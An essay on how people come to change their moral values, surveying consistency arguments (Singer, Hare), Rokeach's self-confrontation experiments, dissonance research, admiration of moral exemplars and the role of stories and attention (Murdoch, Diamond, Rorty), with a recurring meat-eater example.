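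Her reasoning relies on her quick reactions as much as on her slow thinking. She decides that intelligence is irrelevant because considering it makes no difference to how she feels, not because a theory implies it. Campbell and Kumar think that over a long period this kind of reasoning changes the quick reactions, so that a crated sow would eventually look as pitiful to her at first glance as a crated dog. Her kindness would then extend to pigs, which is a deeper change than a new opinion about eating pork.

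Two responses to different cases are practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions were the cases the same. For example, someone might want to rescue one animal from a crate but be willing to pay to keep another in one, and nobody could do both to the same animal. The responses can be emotions or motives as well as beliefs, so a person can be inconsistent in this sense without believing a contradiction.

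The main example comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. They began to nurse him, but the mother came to think they had to hand him over, since the Nazis would murder the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, and the family decided to help Jan despite the danger.

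She could have been just as consistent by answering that the family in Oslo ought to surrender Marius too. Paulo adds that the outcome probably depended on her seeing Jan as a fellow Norwegian. If he had been a foreigner, she might have regarded that as a relevant difference and felt no inconsistency.

### Which judgment gives way

Someone whose judgments conflict can't consistently keep them all, but logic doesn't determine which one to drop. Fanselow finds the same gap in reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls made famous, in which a person adjusts principles and intuitions until they fit together. When an intuition and a principle conflict, the method requires the person to revise one of them but doesn't specify which.

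So the meat-eater can give up bacon or decide that she has been sentimental about dogs. She can also look for a relevant difference. Perhaps she owes her own dog special care because it belongs to her household, much as she owes more to her own children than to other people's. That would explain why she paid for her dog's hip operation and wouldn't pay for a stranger's dog to have one, but not why she would call the police about the dog down the road.

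The meat-eater can also resolve the conflict by changing a factual belief. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked people who expected to eat either meat or fruit to write about how farmers raise animals for meat. Those who expected meat attributed less of a mind to the animal. A friend who leaves the meat-eater uncomfortable about the conflict may therefore make her factual beliefs less accurate.

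Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is probably the most famous argument of this type. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will ruin his clothes, but almost everyone thinks he must do it. Yet most of them also think it acceptable to spend money on luxuries when it could save a starving child abroad. Singer argues that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. Distance in itself seems irrelevant. Many other people could also help the starving child, but if Singer adds idle bystanders to the pond, the duty to wade in seems as strong as before. He argues that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.

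Singer relies on his readers being far more certain about the pond than about charity. They usually are, but Travis Timmerman uses a different pond case to argue against him in *Sometimes There Is Nothing Wrong with Letting a Child Drown* (2015). He imagines a woman who passes hundreds of ponds every day for the rest of her life, each with a drowning child in it, and who loses a few hundred dollars for every child she saves. He thinks she is allowed to go home at some point and keep something for herself. If that is right, Singer's pond is a misleading comparison, because the rescuer there makes only one sacrifice, whereas the need for aid never ends. Singer's defenders can reply that the woman must still save a great many children first. Even on Timmerman's view, most well-off people may be giving too little.

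Many readers accept Singer's conclusion but don't give their money away. They have replaced a conflict between two judgments with one between their values and their conduct. Kumar and May report that even professional ethicists give no more to charity than other academics.

Something as trivial as the order in which people hear the cases can also affect which judgment they revise. Most people think it permissible to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Those who consider the push first and condemn it are more likely to condemn pulling the lever too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats the influence of order as a lapse in clear thinking, and notes that professional philosophers are prone to it too. Kumar and May think that people are reasoning consistently, by applying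 their verdict on one case to the other. Both descriptions could be correct, since these people do judge the two cases alike, but might have judged both actions permissible if they had started with the lever.

### Hare and the fanatic

R. M. Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, hoped that the logic of moral language would leave people fewer ways to escape a charge of inconsistency. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that moral judgments are universalizable. A person who judges that someone ought to do something must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, including imaginary cases in which she and someone else have swapped places. He also thought that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that nobody sincerely accepts one without favoring the action it recommends.

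In his example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B is tempted to say that he ought to have A imprisoned. But then he must also accept that C ought to have him imprisoned, and he doesn't want that at all. So he can't sincerely make the judgment. (B would be in the same position if he owed nobody anything, because he would still have to consider the imaginary case in which he did.)

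Hare's method gives the meat-eater more to think about than a comparison with a dog. If she judges it permissible to keep sows in crates, she must accept this for a case in which she herself has a sow's life, with everything that the sow feels and wants. Most people would find that hard to accept once they had pictured it. For Hare, the argument depends on facts, logic, the person's own inclinations and her imagination, and it can fail if any of these is missing. (He ate little meat himself, and called himself a demi-vegetarian.)

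Hare admitted that some people could still escape the argument. An amoralist can decline to make moral judgments, so there is nothing to universalize. A fanatic makes the judgment and accepts what follows from it. Hare's fanatic is a Nazi who thinks Jews ought to die and sincerely says that he and his family ought to die too if they turn out to be Jewish, so he isn't inconsistent. Hare thought such people were very rare, and that most Nazis supported the killing only because they had never properly imagined being among the victims.

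Hare tried to limit this escape in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that anyone who fully grasps another person's suffering will want just as strongly not to suffer like that in the other's place. The fanatic would then need a desire strong enough to outweigh the desires of all his victims, and Hare doubted that anyone has one. But it isn't obvious that fully grasping a desire means sharing it. The meat-eater's brother, who cares little about chickens, can easily say that if he were a chicken, it would be fine for her to eat him. He risks nothing by saying this, because he will never be a chicken, and it is hard to tell whether he has imagined the situation or is refusing to.

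### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

Hare's fanatic is a logical possibility, but Milton Rokeach wanted to know how people actually change when shown an inconsistency. In work he summarised in 1971, he looked for inconsistencies that people had lived with for years without noticing, and pointed them out. Psychologists call this method self-confrontation.

His participants, students at Michigan State University, ranked 18 values for themselves and then guessed how other students there would rank them. Next they saw a table of the average rankings of 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about anyone else's. After saying whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement, the participants saw a second table. Students who had taken part in civil rights demonstrations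 had ranked equality fifth and freedom sixth, while those who didn't sympathise with the movement had ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter wondered aloud whether these unsympathetic students wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to other people's. Finally, the participants compared their own rankings with the tables and marked those of their rankings they were dissatisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

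After 15 to 17 months, equality had risen by 2.68 places among the 176 students from the experimental group who answered again, and by 0.32 places among 147 controls. The experimental group's attitudes to civil rights had hardly changed after three weeks, but were more favourable after three to five months. The students also received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), inviting them to join for a dollar, and another about a year later. Neither letter mentioned the experiment. Students in the experimental group were more than twice as likely to respond as the controls.

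This is a remarkable effect for one short session. Rokeach attributed it to self-dissatisfaction. A student who thinks of himself as fair-minded finds that he has ranked equality near the bottom, is unhappy with himself, and moves it up. Logic alone doesn't determine which side of an inconsistency to give up, but if Rokeach is right, people keep their picture of themselves and change whatever doesn't fit it.

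The students may instead have been copying other people. Freedom rose too, by about a place and a half, although the experimenter had just implied that students gave it too much priority over equality. Freedom came first in the table because it had the best average rank, but many students could still have ranked it fifth or sixth, and they would have seen it much higher in the table than in their own lists. Copying the average student can't explain why equality rose, since it was only eleventh in the table, but the students could have been copying the demonstrators, whom the experimenter had described flatteringly.

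McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, tried to find out which parts of the session mattered. He tested 300 white students and randomly assigned them to five groups three weeks later. Four weeks after that, he retested the 287 who remained. Apart from a control group of 54, each group went through either the whole session or a version with one part missing.

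| Session | Students | Equality: places above control group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 | 1.9 |
| Without ranking their own values | 57 | 0.8 |
| Without the experimenter's interpretation | 62 | 0.3 |
| Without other students' rankings | 58 | 0.3 |

Only the complete session had a clear effect on equality, and the effect of leaving out the students' own rankings was borderline. Students who saw the tables but had to interpret them on their own hardly changed. This suggests that people may not spot their own inconsistencies even with the evidence in front of them.

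McLellan thinks that students need to see their peers' rankings to be convinced that vague words such as "equality" stand for things they really care about, and need the interpretation to get past their own defences. But peers' views, combined with an authority's opinion of them, could also create social pressure. The experiment shows that the experimenter's opinion alone wasn't enough, but doesn't rule out pressure from the two combined. The NAACP letters are better evidence against social pressure, because they came months later and joining cost money.

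Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested the role of self-image more directly. He took students who had ranked equality between thirteenth and eighteenth and divided them into those whose low ranking seemed to clash with how they saw themselves and those whose ranking seemed to fit. Five weeks after a self-confrontation session, equality had risen significantly only in the first group. Grube concluded that the method can move people towards their self-image but not away from it. His result supports this only for raising equality, because he didn't also try to lower it in students who saw themselves as egalitarians.

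McLellan describes a study in which Waddell tried to make black students at a southern university more militant by suggesting that those who ranked world peace first cared too little about the oppression of black people. The students' rankings differed from the control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan points out that Waddell was asking them to give up a value they cherished, whereas Rokeach's students could rank equality higher without giving up freedom.

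The other failure was in the US Army. In *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983) studied 178 new infantry officers who had given a low rating to physical fitness, national security or a sense of accomplishment. About half got a letter telling them that their peers rated the value higher and that successful senior officers rated it highly. By the end of the 14-week course, ratings had risen by about a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not the officers had received a letter. (People with unusually low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.) Officers who got a letter about accomplishment did earn better ratings for leadership in the field and ran two miles in less time, but there were only 40 officers in that comparison, and most other comparisons showed no such benefit. Pleban and colleagues suspect that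 they chose values with too little connection to performance. A low rating may also not have bothered the officers if they had never thought of themselves as people who prized those values.

*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) tested the method outside the classroom. One evening in 1979, the three network stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington state broadcast the same half-hour programme, which confronted viewers with Americans' rankings of freedom, equality and "a world of beauty". Viewers in the nearby city of Yakima couldn't receive it. People who watched without interruption came to rank equality and a world of beauty higher, and they gave more money than non-viewers when organisations with related causes wrote to them two to three months later. The result is impressive for half an hour of television, though people chose whether to watch, and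 those who did may have been more generous to begin with. The comparison with Yakima helps, but the two places may differ in other ways.

### Asking people for their reasons

Asking people for their reasons for holding a value can sometimes unsettle it, even if no one points out a conflict. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as Truisms*, argued that many values are like the belief that people should brush their teeth. Almost everyone holds them and hardly anyone questions them, so few people have arguments ready for them. Participants who were asked to analyse their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values more than other participants did. This effect disappeared when participants had first received supporting arguments.

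If the meat-eater says that kindness matters enormously and a friend asks why, she may find that she has very little to say. But the friend can't control how she responds to this, and she might decide that kindness matters less than she thought. Maio and Olson predicted that ratings would change, but not in which direction. Thinking about reasons can also make people more likely to act on a value. In later experiments, reported in *Addressing Discrepancies between Values and Behavior* (2001), Maio, Olson and colleagues found that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality treated others more equally than people who had only been reminded of the value.

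### Whether the reasoning is only rationalization

All of these methods work only if judgments respond to reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments mostly don't. He thinks people judge by feeling and then look for reasons to defend their judgment. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. In one story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Many people say that it was wrong and offer reasons that the story has already ruled out. When the interviewer points this out, they admit that they can't explain their judgment but stick to it. If the meat-eater's judgments work like this, her friend's questions will only lead her to look for new ways to defend them.

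Kumar and May reply that people can have a reason without being able to state it. They may sense that incest risks serious harm even if none followed this time, and experiments have found that people's judgments about such taboos vary with how risky they think the act was. Dumbfounding may also be unusual, since almost anyone can easily explain why assault is wrong. Even a reason someone makes up afterwards can matter later, because people often feel obliged to live up to reasons they have given in front of friends.

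That last point seems to deserve more weight than the others, because consistency reasoning needs reasons that people have committed themselves to. A friend can't easily challenge a reason that the meat-eater is unaware of, but if she defends bacon by saying that pigs are stupid, he can ask whether she would also eat stupid dogs. Kumar and May also accept part of Haidt's case. They think principles make rationalization easy, because people can interpret them strictly or loosely as it suits them, or choose whichever principle supports what they already wanted to do. Comparing cases leaves less room for this, though people can still invent differences between the cases.

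Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested whether argument could shift judgments about a story of this kind. Some participants read a strong argument that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so is no guide when the couple use contraception. Others read a weak argument that the act brought more love into the world. Some answered at once, and others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among those who had to wait. This result is hard to explain if reasoning merely defends a verdict already fixed. It also suggests that interviewers who expect an immediate answer will underestimate how much an argument can change people's judgments.

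Outside the laboratory, Kumar and May point to Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which was notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with signs attacking gay people. She argued with strangers on Twitter for years and became friends with some of them. Adrian Chen reported in *Unfollow* (2015) that one of these friends, a Jewish blogger called David Abitbol, asked her about a sign calling for gay people to be put to death. He pointed out that Jesus had said only someone without sin should cast the first stone, and that her own mother had had a child outside marriage. Phelps-Roper had no good answer. She stopped carrying that sign, but she stayed in the church and kept the rest of its beliefs for a time before leaving in 2012.

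Even though Phelps-Roper took the conflict seriously, at first she changed only as much as she needed to remove it. She says that she might never have changed without the arguments, but that she would not have listened to them if her friends had not been kind. By then she was also unhappy about how the church's elders were treating her mother, and nobody can be certain how much each of these contributed. Kumar and May warn that people find it hard to tell by introspection what changed their minds.

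### Cognitive dissonance

The usual explanation of why people resolve a conflict is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people find inconsistency among their beliefs, attitudes and actions unpleasant, and change one of them to relieve the feeling. Much of the classic evidence comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. If the theory is right, people who believe they chose freely to write the essay should feel more dissonance, and so change their opinion more, than people who felt they had to.

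Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In 39 laboratories in 19 countries, 4,898 people wrote either an essay against their own opinion, with much or little sense of choice, or an essay on a neutral subject. The sense of choice made no significant difference to their attitudes. But people who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments for it, which doesn't require discomfort.

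The result weakens the most familiar evidence that inconsistency itself drives people to change. The third step of Campbell and Kumar's account, in which the meat-eater finds the conflict unpleasant and wants to end it, therefore needs separate support. Researchers could measure people's discomfort when they first see that two of their verdicts conflict, then check whether the most uncomfortable are the most likely to revise one. The result doesn't show that self-confrontation fails, because Rokeach deliberately avoided getting people to act against their attitudes, and he thought the conflict that mattered was between a person's conduct and her view of herself, not between any two beliefs.

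## Admiration for exemplary people

Some of Rokeach's students may have moved equality up their lists simply because they looked up to the civil rights demonstrators. People often pick up a value from someone they admire, without hearing any argument for it. (Identification with a group is a close relative.)

Suppose the meat-eater spends two weeks with a gentle, scrupulous aunt. The aunt keeps hens that stopped laying years ago and gets up on frosty nights to check on them. She cooks without meat but doesn't comment on what other people eat. The meat-eater is a little surprised to find that she admires all this. She would like to be that patient and attentive, so she copies the behaviour she can see. She helps with the hens and eats what her aunt eats, and after she goes home she continues to eat that way on weekdays. Some months later she finds that she cares what happens to chickens, including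 those that have no connection to her aunt.

Admiration can fail to change someone's values at any stage. People admire concert pianists without wanting to practise for six hours a day. A meat-eater who wants to be like her vegetarian aunt may copy the wrong thing, such as her clothes. Or she may copy her aunt's meals for years out of affection and never care about hens. Avoiding meat would then be a derived value, and she would probably give it up if her aunt started eating meat again. If she would carry on regardless, and perhaps try to change her aunt's mind, she has come to care about the hens themselves.

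Aristotle makes a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* between doing just acts and being a just person. A just person must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts first.

### Emulation and exemplarism

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle describes emulation as the pain a person feels when someone like himself has good and honourable things that he lacks but could acquire. An emulous person is pained by his own lack and tries to acquire these things, whereas an envious person is pained that his neighbour has them and would be happy to see the neighbour lose them. Psychologists have since tested both of Aristotle's conditions for emulation, that the model is similar enough to the admirer and that what the model has is within the admirer's reach.

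The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2010) bases a moral theory on admiration in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*. We pick out exemplars by admiring them, and a good person is a person like them. Moral theories more commonly define goodness first and then count people as good if they fit the definition. Zagzebski compares her approach with how people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. They could point to samples and find out later what the samples had in common. In the same way, people can identify an exemplar first and then learn what makes him good by studying his life. She defines a virtue, roughly, as a trait that we admire in an exemplar on reflection, and she defines duty and the good life by reference to exemplars too.

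A Gifford Lectures summary lists her main examples as Confucius, Leopold Socha and Jean Vanier. Socha was a sewer worker and former thief in Lwów who hid Jews in the sewers during the German occupation. He did it for money at first, but continued after the money ran out. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together.

In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), Zagzebski presents the theory as useful for moral education because admiration motivates people. A definition of kindness won't make anyone kind, but someone who admires a kind person usually wants to be a little more like her.

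Immanuel Kant opposed deriving morality from examples. Before we take someone as a model, he argued in his *Groundwork* (1785), we have to judge whether he is fit to be one, and for that we already need moral standards. Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, points out that she relies only on people we admire "upon reflection", but Kant could ask what the reflection consists of. When the meat-eater wonders whether her aunt is kind or merely eccentric, she needs some idea of kindness to decide. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, also has doubts about exemplarism and turns to Adam Smith, who thought that people should check their feelings by asking how an impartial spectator would react.

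Zagzebski can reply that people also had rough ideas about water before they understood it (it is clear, it falls as rain) and corrected them by studying samples. That seems a fair answer to Kant, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison. Samples of water turned out to be the same stuff, whereas the aunt's niece and a boy who admires his grandfather's skill and patience as a hunter may both reflect for years without ever admiring the same people. Admiration can move a person towards whatever the exemplar values, and reflection removes only what she finds she can't admire by her own standards.

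### Elevation

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1771 that seeing or reading about a charitable act makes us strongly want to do charitable acts ourselves. Jonathan Haidt borrowed Jefferson's word "elevation" for the feeling of being moved by another person's goodness. Algoe and Haidt (2009), in *Witnessing excellence in action*, randomly assigned 130 people to watch one of three short videos. One was about Trevor, who as a boy had set up a shelter for homeless people in Philadelphia. Another showed Michael Jordan dunking basketballs, and the third showed stand-up comedians. Afterwards 51 per cent of Trevor's viewers wrote, without prompting, that they wanted to emulate him, compared with 28 per cent of Jordan's and 9 per cent of the comedians'. Trevor's viewers also wanted to do other kinds of good, while many of Jordan's wanted to exercise or advance their careers.

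These were only wishes, and people who have just watched a film about a generous boy can tell which wishes they are expected to report. Psychologists at the University of Plymouth and elsewhere measured behaviour instead. Each of 32 female students watched either a clip of musicians thanking the teachers who had mentored them, a nature documentary or a comedy. The experimenter then pretended that a computer file wouldn't open and told the student she could leave with full credit. As the student got up, the experimenter asked whether she would mind doing some boring sums for another study. Those who had seen the musicians worked on the sums for 41 minutes on average, compared with 20 after the documentary and 24 after the comedy.

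A good mood doesn't explain this, since the three groups reported being about equally happy. Copying doesn't explain it either, because doing sums has nothing to do with mentoring. But each group had only about ten women, and the researchers didn't follow them after the session.

More exposure doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. In a later experiment, 227 people repeatedly watched videos of either exceptional kindness or nature over 11 days. The kindness videos didn't directly increase people's intention to help others or how much they shared knowledge at work, though they seemed to help indirectly when viewers felt elevated.

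Elevation may also work mainly by getting people to act on values they already hold. Roper, one of the Plymouth researchers, tested this by having some participants first think about something good in themselves. Elevation still increased helping afterwards, especially in those who had just recalled their own past good deeds. Sparks, Fessler and Holbrook (2019), in *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion*, found that people feel elevation more strongly if they already expect others to be cooperative.

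The best evidence that elevation affects people who lack the relevant value comes from Freeman, Aquino and McFerran (2009). They studied white Americans, some of whom strongly favoured a hierarchy of social groups, an outlook that usually goes with giving less to black charities. After films or stories about compassion, people gave more to a black college fund, and the link between that outlook and lower giving weakened. Those who favoured hierarchy may still have been acting on a kindness they already had, but which their views about race normally held back.

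### Copying an act and acquiring a value

There is much more evidence that people copy helpful acts. *Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) combined 88 studies with 25,354 participants. Seeing someone help raised people's own helping by 0.45 standard deviations. If helping follows a bell curve, the average person who saw a helpful model helped more than about 67 per cent of those who didn't. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results, a problem Jung and colleagues discuss.

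The effect was larger when the model got a reward for helping, and when participants could help the model instead of someone else. So some participants may have learned that helping is rewarded, or wanted to be nice to a generous person. But the effect was also larger when the model had helped other people than when the model had helped the participants, which is hard to explain as returning a favour.

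None of this shows that anyone acquired a value. To find out whether the meat-eater did, a researcher would need to observe her months later, away from her aunt, in a situation her aunt had never shown her how to handle, such as finding an injured pigeon. If she had only copied her aunt's meals, she would have no example to follow. *Rethinking emulation* makes a related criticism of Zagzebski, that admiring exemplars is not enough to explain how a person acquires practical wisdom. Practical wisdom is the ability to make good ethical decisions, and it is the aim of character education in Aristotle's tradition.

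### Which exemplars people follow

In *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) gave Korean undergraduates modest or extreme versions of five stories about students who volunteered. For instance, one student tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in the modest version and about 15 hours in the extreme one. A control group read news reports. Six weeks later, 54 of the original 59 participants reported how much they were volunteering. Those who had read the modest versions had increased their hours more than the control group, but it wasn't clear that those who had read the extreme versions had.

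The title claims a bit more than this experiment supports. In the main analysis, the difference between the modest and extreme versions was not statistically significant. Readers of both versions, unlike the control group, also wrote letters urging their friends to volunteer, and writing such a letter could shame a person into volunteering.

Han and colleagues then worked with 107 pupils in four classes at a Seoul middle school. For eight weeks, two classes discussed good people they knew, such as a teacher who volunteered, and the other two discussed figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King. Pupils found both kinds of exemplar equally moving, but they thought the people they knew were much easier to emulate, and those who had discussed them ended up doing more voluntary work. Every class discussed exemplars, so it is unclear whether the famous figures discouraged pupils from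 volunteering or just encouraged them less.

A familiar teacher is both more like the pupils and easier to match. In *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality?*, Han, Workman and colleagues tried to separate these two qualities. They had 401 online workers and 218 American students each read 26 short stories of a single type. Depending on the type, a character might give a homeless person $5 or $1,000, and might be American or German. The type of story made no significant difference to how much people gave or planned to volunteer. But readers who felt that the characters' backgrounds resembled their own tended to feel more elevated, and the more elevated they felt, the more their willingness to volunteer grew. Undemanding deeds had no such advantage, and the online workers found them less elevating. These links are correlations, and generous readers may find it easier to see themselves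 in generous characters. Still, if a friend wants to introduce the meat-eater to an exemplar, choosing someone she recognises herself in probably matters more than choosing someone whose example is easy to follow.

### Why good people can be annoying

Exemplary people can also put others off. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), students worked out who had committed a burglary from evidence that pointed to the only black suspect. They then learned that another participant had refused to do the task because it was racist. Students who had gone along with the task disliked him, but onlookers who had not taken part didn't. The students disliked him largely because they expected him to look down on them, and the dislike vanished when they had first written about a quality or value of their own that mattered to them.

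Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians. Forty-seven per cent gave something negative, and their words were more negative the more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, people rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. So the aunt's tact helps only up to a point, because her niece can still imagine being judged. It might help more if the aunt mentioned something she admires in her niece.

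Some people are put off by saints for reasons other than defensiveness. In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand, and she can't enjoy a wicked joke. Wolf thought her life would be strangely barren, and was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most lived like that. In Wolf's view, it can be reasonable to admire a saint's goodness without wanting to be a saint.

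Monin's students can't have been responding to a barren life, since all they knew was that a man had refused one task. But the meat-eater could easily use Wolf's argument as an excuse. To check, we can ask whether she would find the aunt's life just as narrow if the aunt had given the same hours to orchids. Vanessa Carbonell also questions how well Wolf's picture fits real people. Her example in *What Moral Saints Look Like* (2009) is Paul Farmer, a doctor who spent much of his life treating poor people in Haiti and whom she presents as saintly but far from dull.

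### Admiring the wrong person

Vanier died in 2019. The following year, L'Arche published an inquiry that had heard credible accounts from six women whom he had drawn into manipulative sexual relationships, often while acting as their spiritual guide. Many thoughtful people had admired him for decades, and reflection hadn't corrected their view of him because they didn't know the facts. Zagzebski's defenders can say that his admirers mistook him for an exemplar, much as prospectors mistake pyrite for gold. That reply preserves her definition but does little to protect admirers from such mistakes. The inquiry's findings don't mean that people should give up everything they learned from him. Someone who came to care about disabled people through Vanier can go on caring about them, just as the meat-eater can go on caring about hens if her aunt disappoints her.

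Admiration can also spread from one quality to others, which psychologists call a halo effect. In the experiment with the videos, people who watched Jordan play basketball rated how far he exceeded a normal person's kindness, generosity or other moral virtue, on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave him 3.2 on average, while the comedians got 0.4. His score is high for a video of basketball, though some viewers may have known about his charity work or counted his dedication as a virtue.

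Algoe and Haidt draw on a theory by Henrich and Gil-White (2001) that could explain the spread. Humans learn most of what they know by copying, so it pays to defer to people who excel at something. But a learner often can't tell which of an expert's habits made him successful, and may therefore copy more or less everything. A young cook who reveres a great chef may pick up his contempt for vegetarians along with his knife skills. (Leaders who exploit their followers' devotion benefit from the same tendency.)

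### Reasons for a value one doesn't yet have

At the start of her fortnight, the meat-eater sees nothing in an old hen worth getting up for, and it is hard to say what reason she could have to become someone who does. If her reason is that hens matter, she already cares about them. If she wants her aunt's approval, she has no reason to go any further once she gets it.

Agnes Callard addresses this puzzle in *Aspiration* (2018). Her example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, so she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But she would be dissatisfied if she got only chocolate and a good grade out of the class. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully grasp. Part of the reason is something she can appreciate now, such as the chocolate or her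 admiration for a teacher. She treats this as a stand-in for the value of the music itself, which she expects to understand better later.

The meat-eater could help with the hens in the same spirit. If asked why, she might say that her aunt seems to see something in them that she doesn't see yet. She helps because she admires her aunt, but if that were still her only reason a year later, she would think she had missed the point.

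A sceptic can object that this requires no special kind of reason. The meat-eater already wants to be a good person and trusts her aunt's judgment, so she has ordinary evidence that caring about hens is part of being good. Callard can answer that the meat-eater wants something more specific than being a good person. She wants to see what her aunt sees in hens, though she can't yet say what that is.

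But Callard's answer leaves a harder difficulty. The boy who admires his grandfather may also sense something in hunting that he can't yet appreciate, and so may a recruit who admires the leader of a violent gang. If a proleptic reason counts whatever value it leads to, the recruit has as good a reason to go on as the music student. It is more plausible that it counts only when that value is real, but then none of the three can tell by introspection whether they have such a reason, and an aspirant has to look for evidence beyond her own sense of promise. For instance, she can watch how people who already have the value treat those who don't share it, and listen to some who acquired it and later gave it up.

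## Stories and imagined points of view

The meat-eater came to care about hens through her aunt. She could also have come to care about them by imagining a hen's life, which doesn't require admiring the hen.

Suppose a woman has known about sow crates for years, and then reads a short story that follows one sow through a single night. The fact may become vivid enough to come back to her at the meat counter for the first time. She may get some sense of what it is like to live in the crate, where the worst part might be the boredom. In the following weeks, she may also notice things she used to overlook, such as the livestock lorry she gets stuck behind every Thursday.

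### Looking again

*The Idea of Perfection*, an essay by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but vulgar and tiresomely childish, though she never lets this show. Then it occurs to her that she is old-fashioned, perhaps a snob and certainly jealous, so she decides to look again. Over time, she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch lets us suppose that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died in the meantime, so her behavior can't have caused the change.

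Murdoch called this kind of looking "attention". It includes how we think about ourselves and imagine other people. According to Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*, she thought attention made up most of our moral lives.

The mother hasn't learned anything new about how the girl talks or dresses, and nobody has pointed out a contradiction in her views. Her values may not have changed either, if she always liked spontaneity and had failed to recognise it in the girl. Yet she now approves of someone she used to disapprove of. Nobody could tell this from her conduct, because she was always polite.

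The mother may be fooling herself, perhaps because she wants peace with her son. Murdoch accepts that this can happen, and asks us to imagine a case where the mother is moved by fairness or love. Her second look is more believable than her first because she had a reason to distrust the first. Snobbery and jealousy distort how people see each other, and she was trying to correct for both. A person who takes a fresh look at pigs because she is attracted to a vegan has no such reason to distrust her earlier view.

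### Diamond and Rorty

In *Anything but Argument?* (1982), the philosopher Cora Diamond responded to Onora O'Neill's complaint that a book in defence of animals contained too little argument to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic. Diamond replied that argument isn't the only way to reach such people. Charles Dickens, for example, changed how his readers saw children by writing about childhood from a child's point of view, without arguing that children's interests count. Diamond thought readers could still criticise such writing for being sentimental or false.

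*Para além dos argumentos* (Miguens, 2011) discusses a dispute between Cora Diamond and Peter Singer, which arose from her criticism of a moral philosophy centred on arguments. Singer asks people to give an animal's suffering the same weight as similar suffering in a human being. Diamond, who was a vegetarian, pointed out in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) that we don't eat people who have died in accidents, even though this would cause them no suffering, because we don't see a person as something to eat. She thought someone could come to see an animal in a comparable way, as a fellow creature, and that a poem might do more than an argument to bring this about.

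Crary goes further in *Animals*, arguing that seeing animals' lives clearly requires moral imagination. An essay in *The Point* gives an example from a documentary about Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught to sign. He later ended up in a medical laboratory. The workers there want to sign with their chimps about hugging and playing, but the chimps have already lost the life in which they could do those things. A viewer could know all this before watching the documentary and still not have grasped how sad it is.

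The claim that imagination is necessary seems too strong, since many people have given up meat after reading Singer. (His *Animal Liberation* does contain long descriptions of farms, so perhaps his readers were using their imaginations too.)

Richard Rorty wanted stories to replace arguments, at least in promoting human rights. He began his 1993 lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* with the journalist David Rieff's reports from Bosnia that Serbs no longer regarded Muslims as human. A guard who thinks like this can agree that every human being has rights and still torture his prisoners. Fernandes explains in *Richard Rorty On Rights* that Rorty concluded that nobody can justify human rights and that reason is useless for promoting them. Rorty recommended "sentimental education", which means telling people detailed stories about strangers until they see those strangers as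 people like themselves. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes him assigning this task to journalists' reports, comic books and especially novels.

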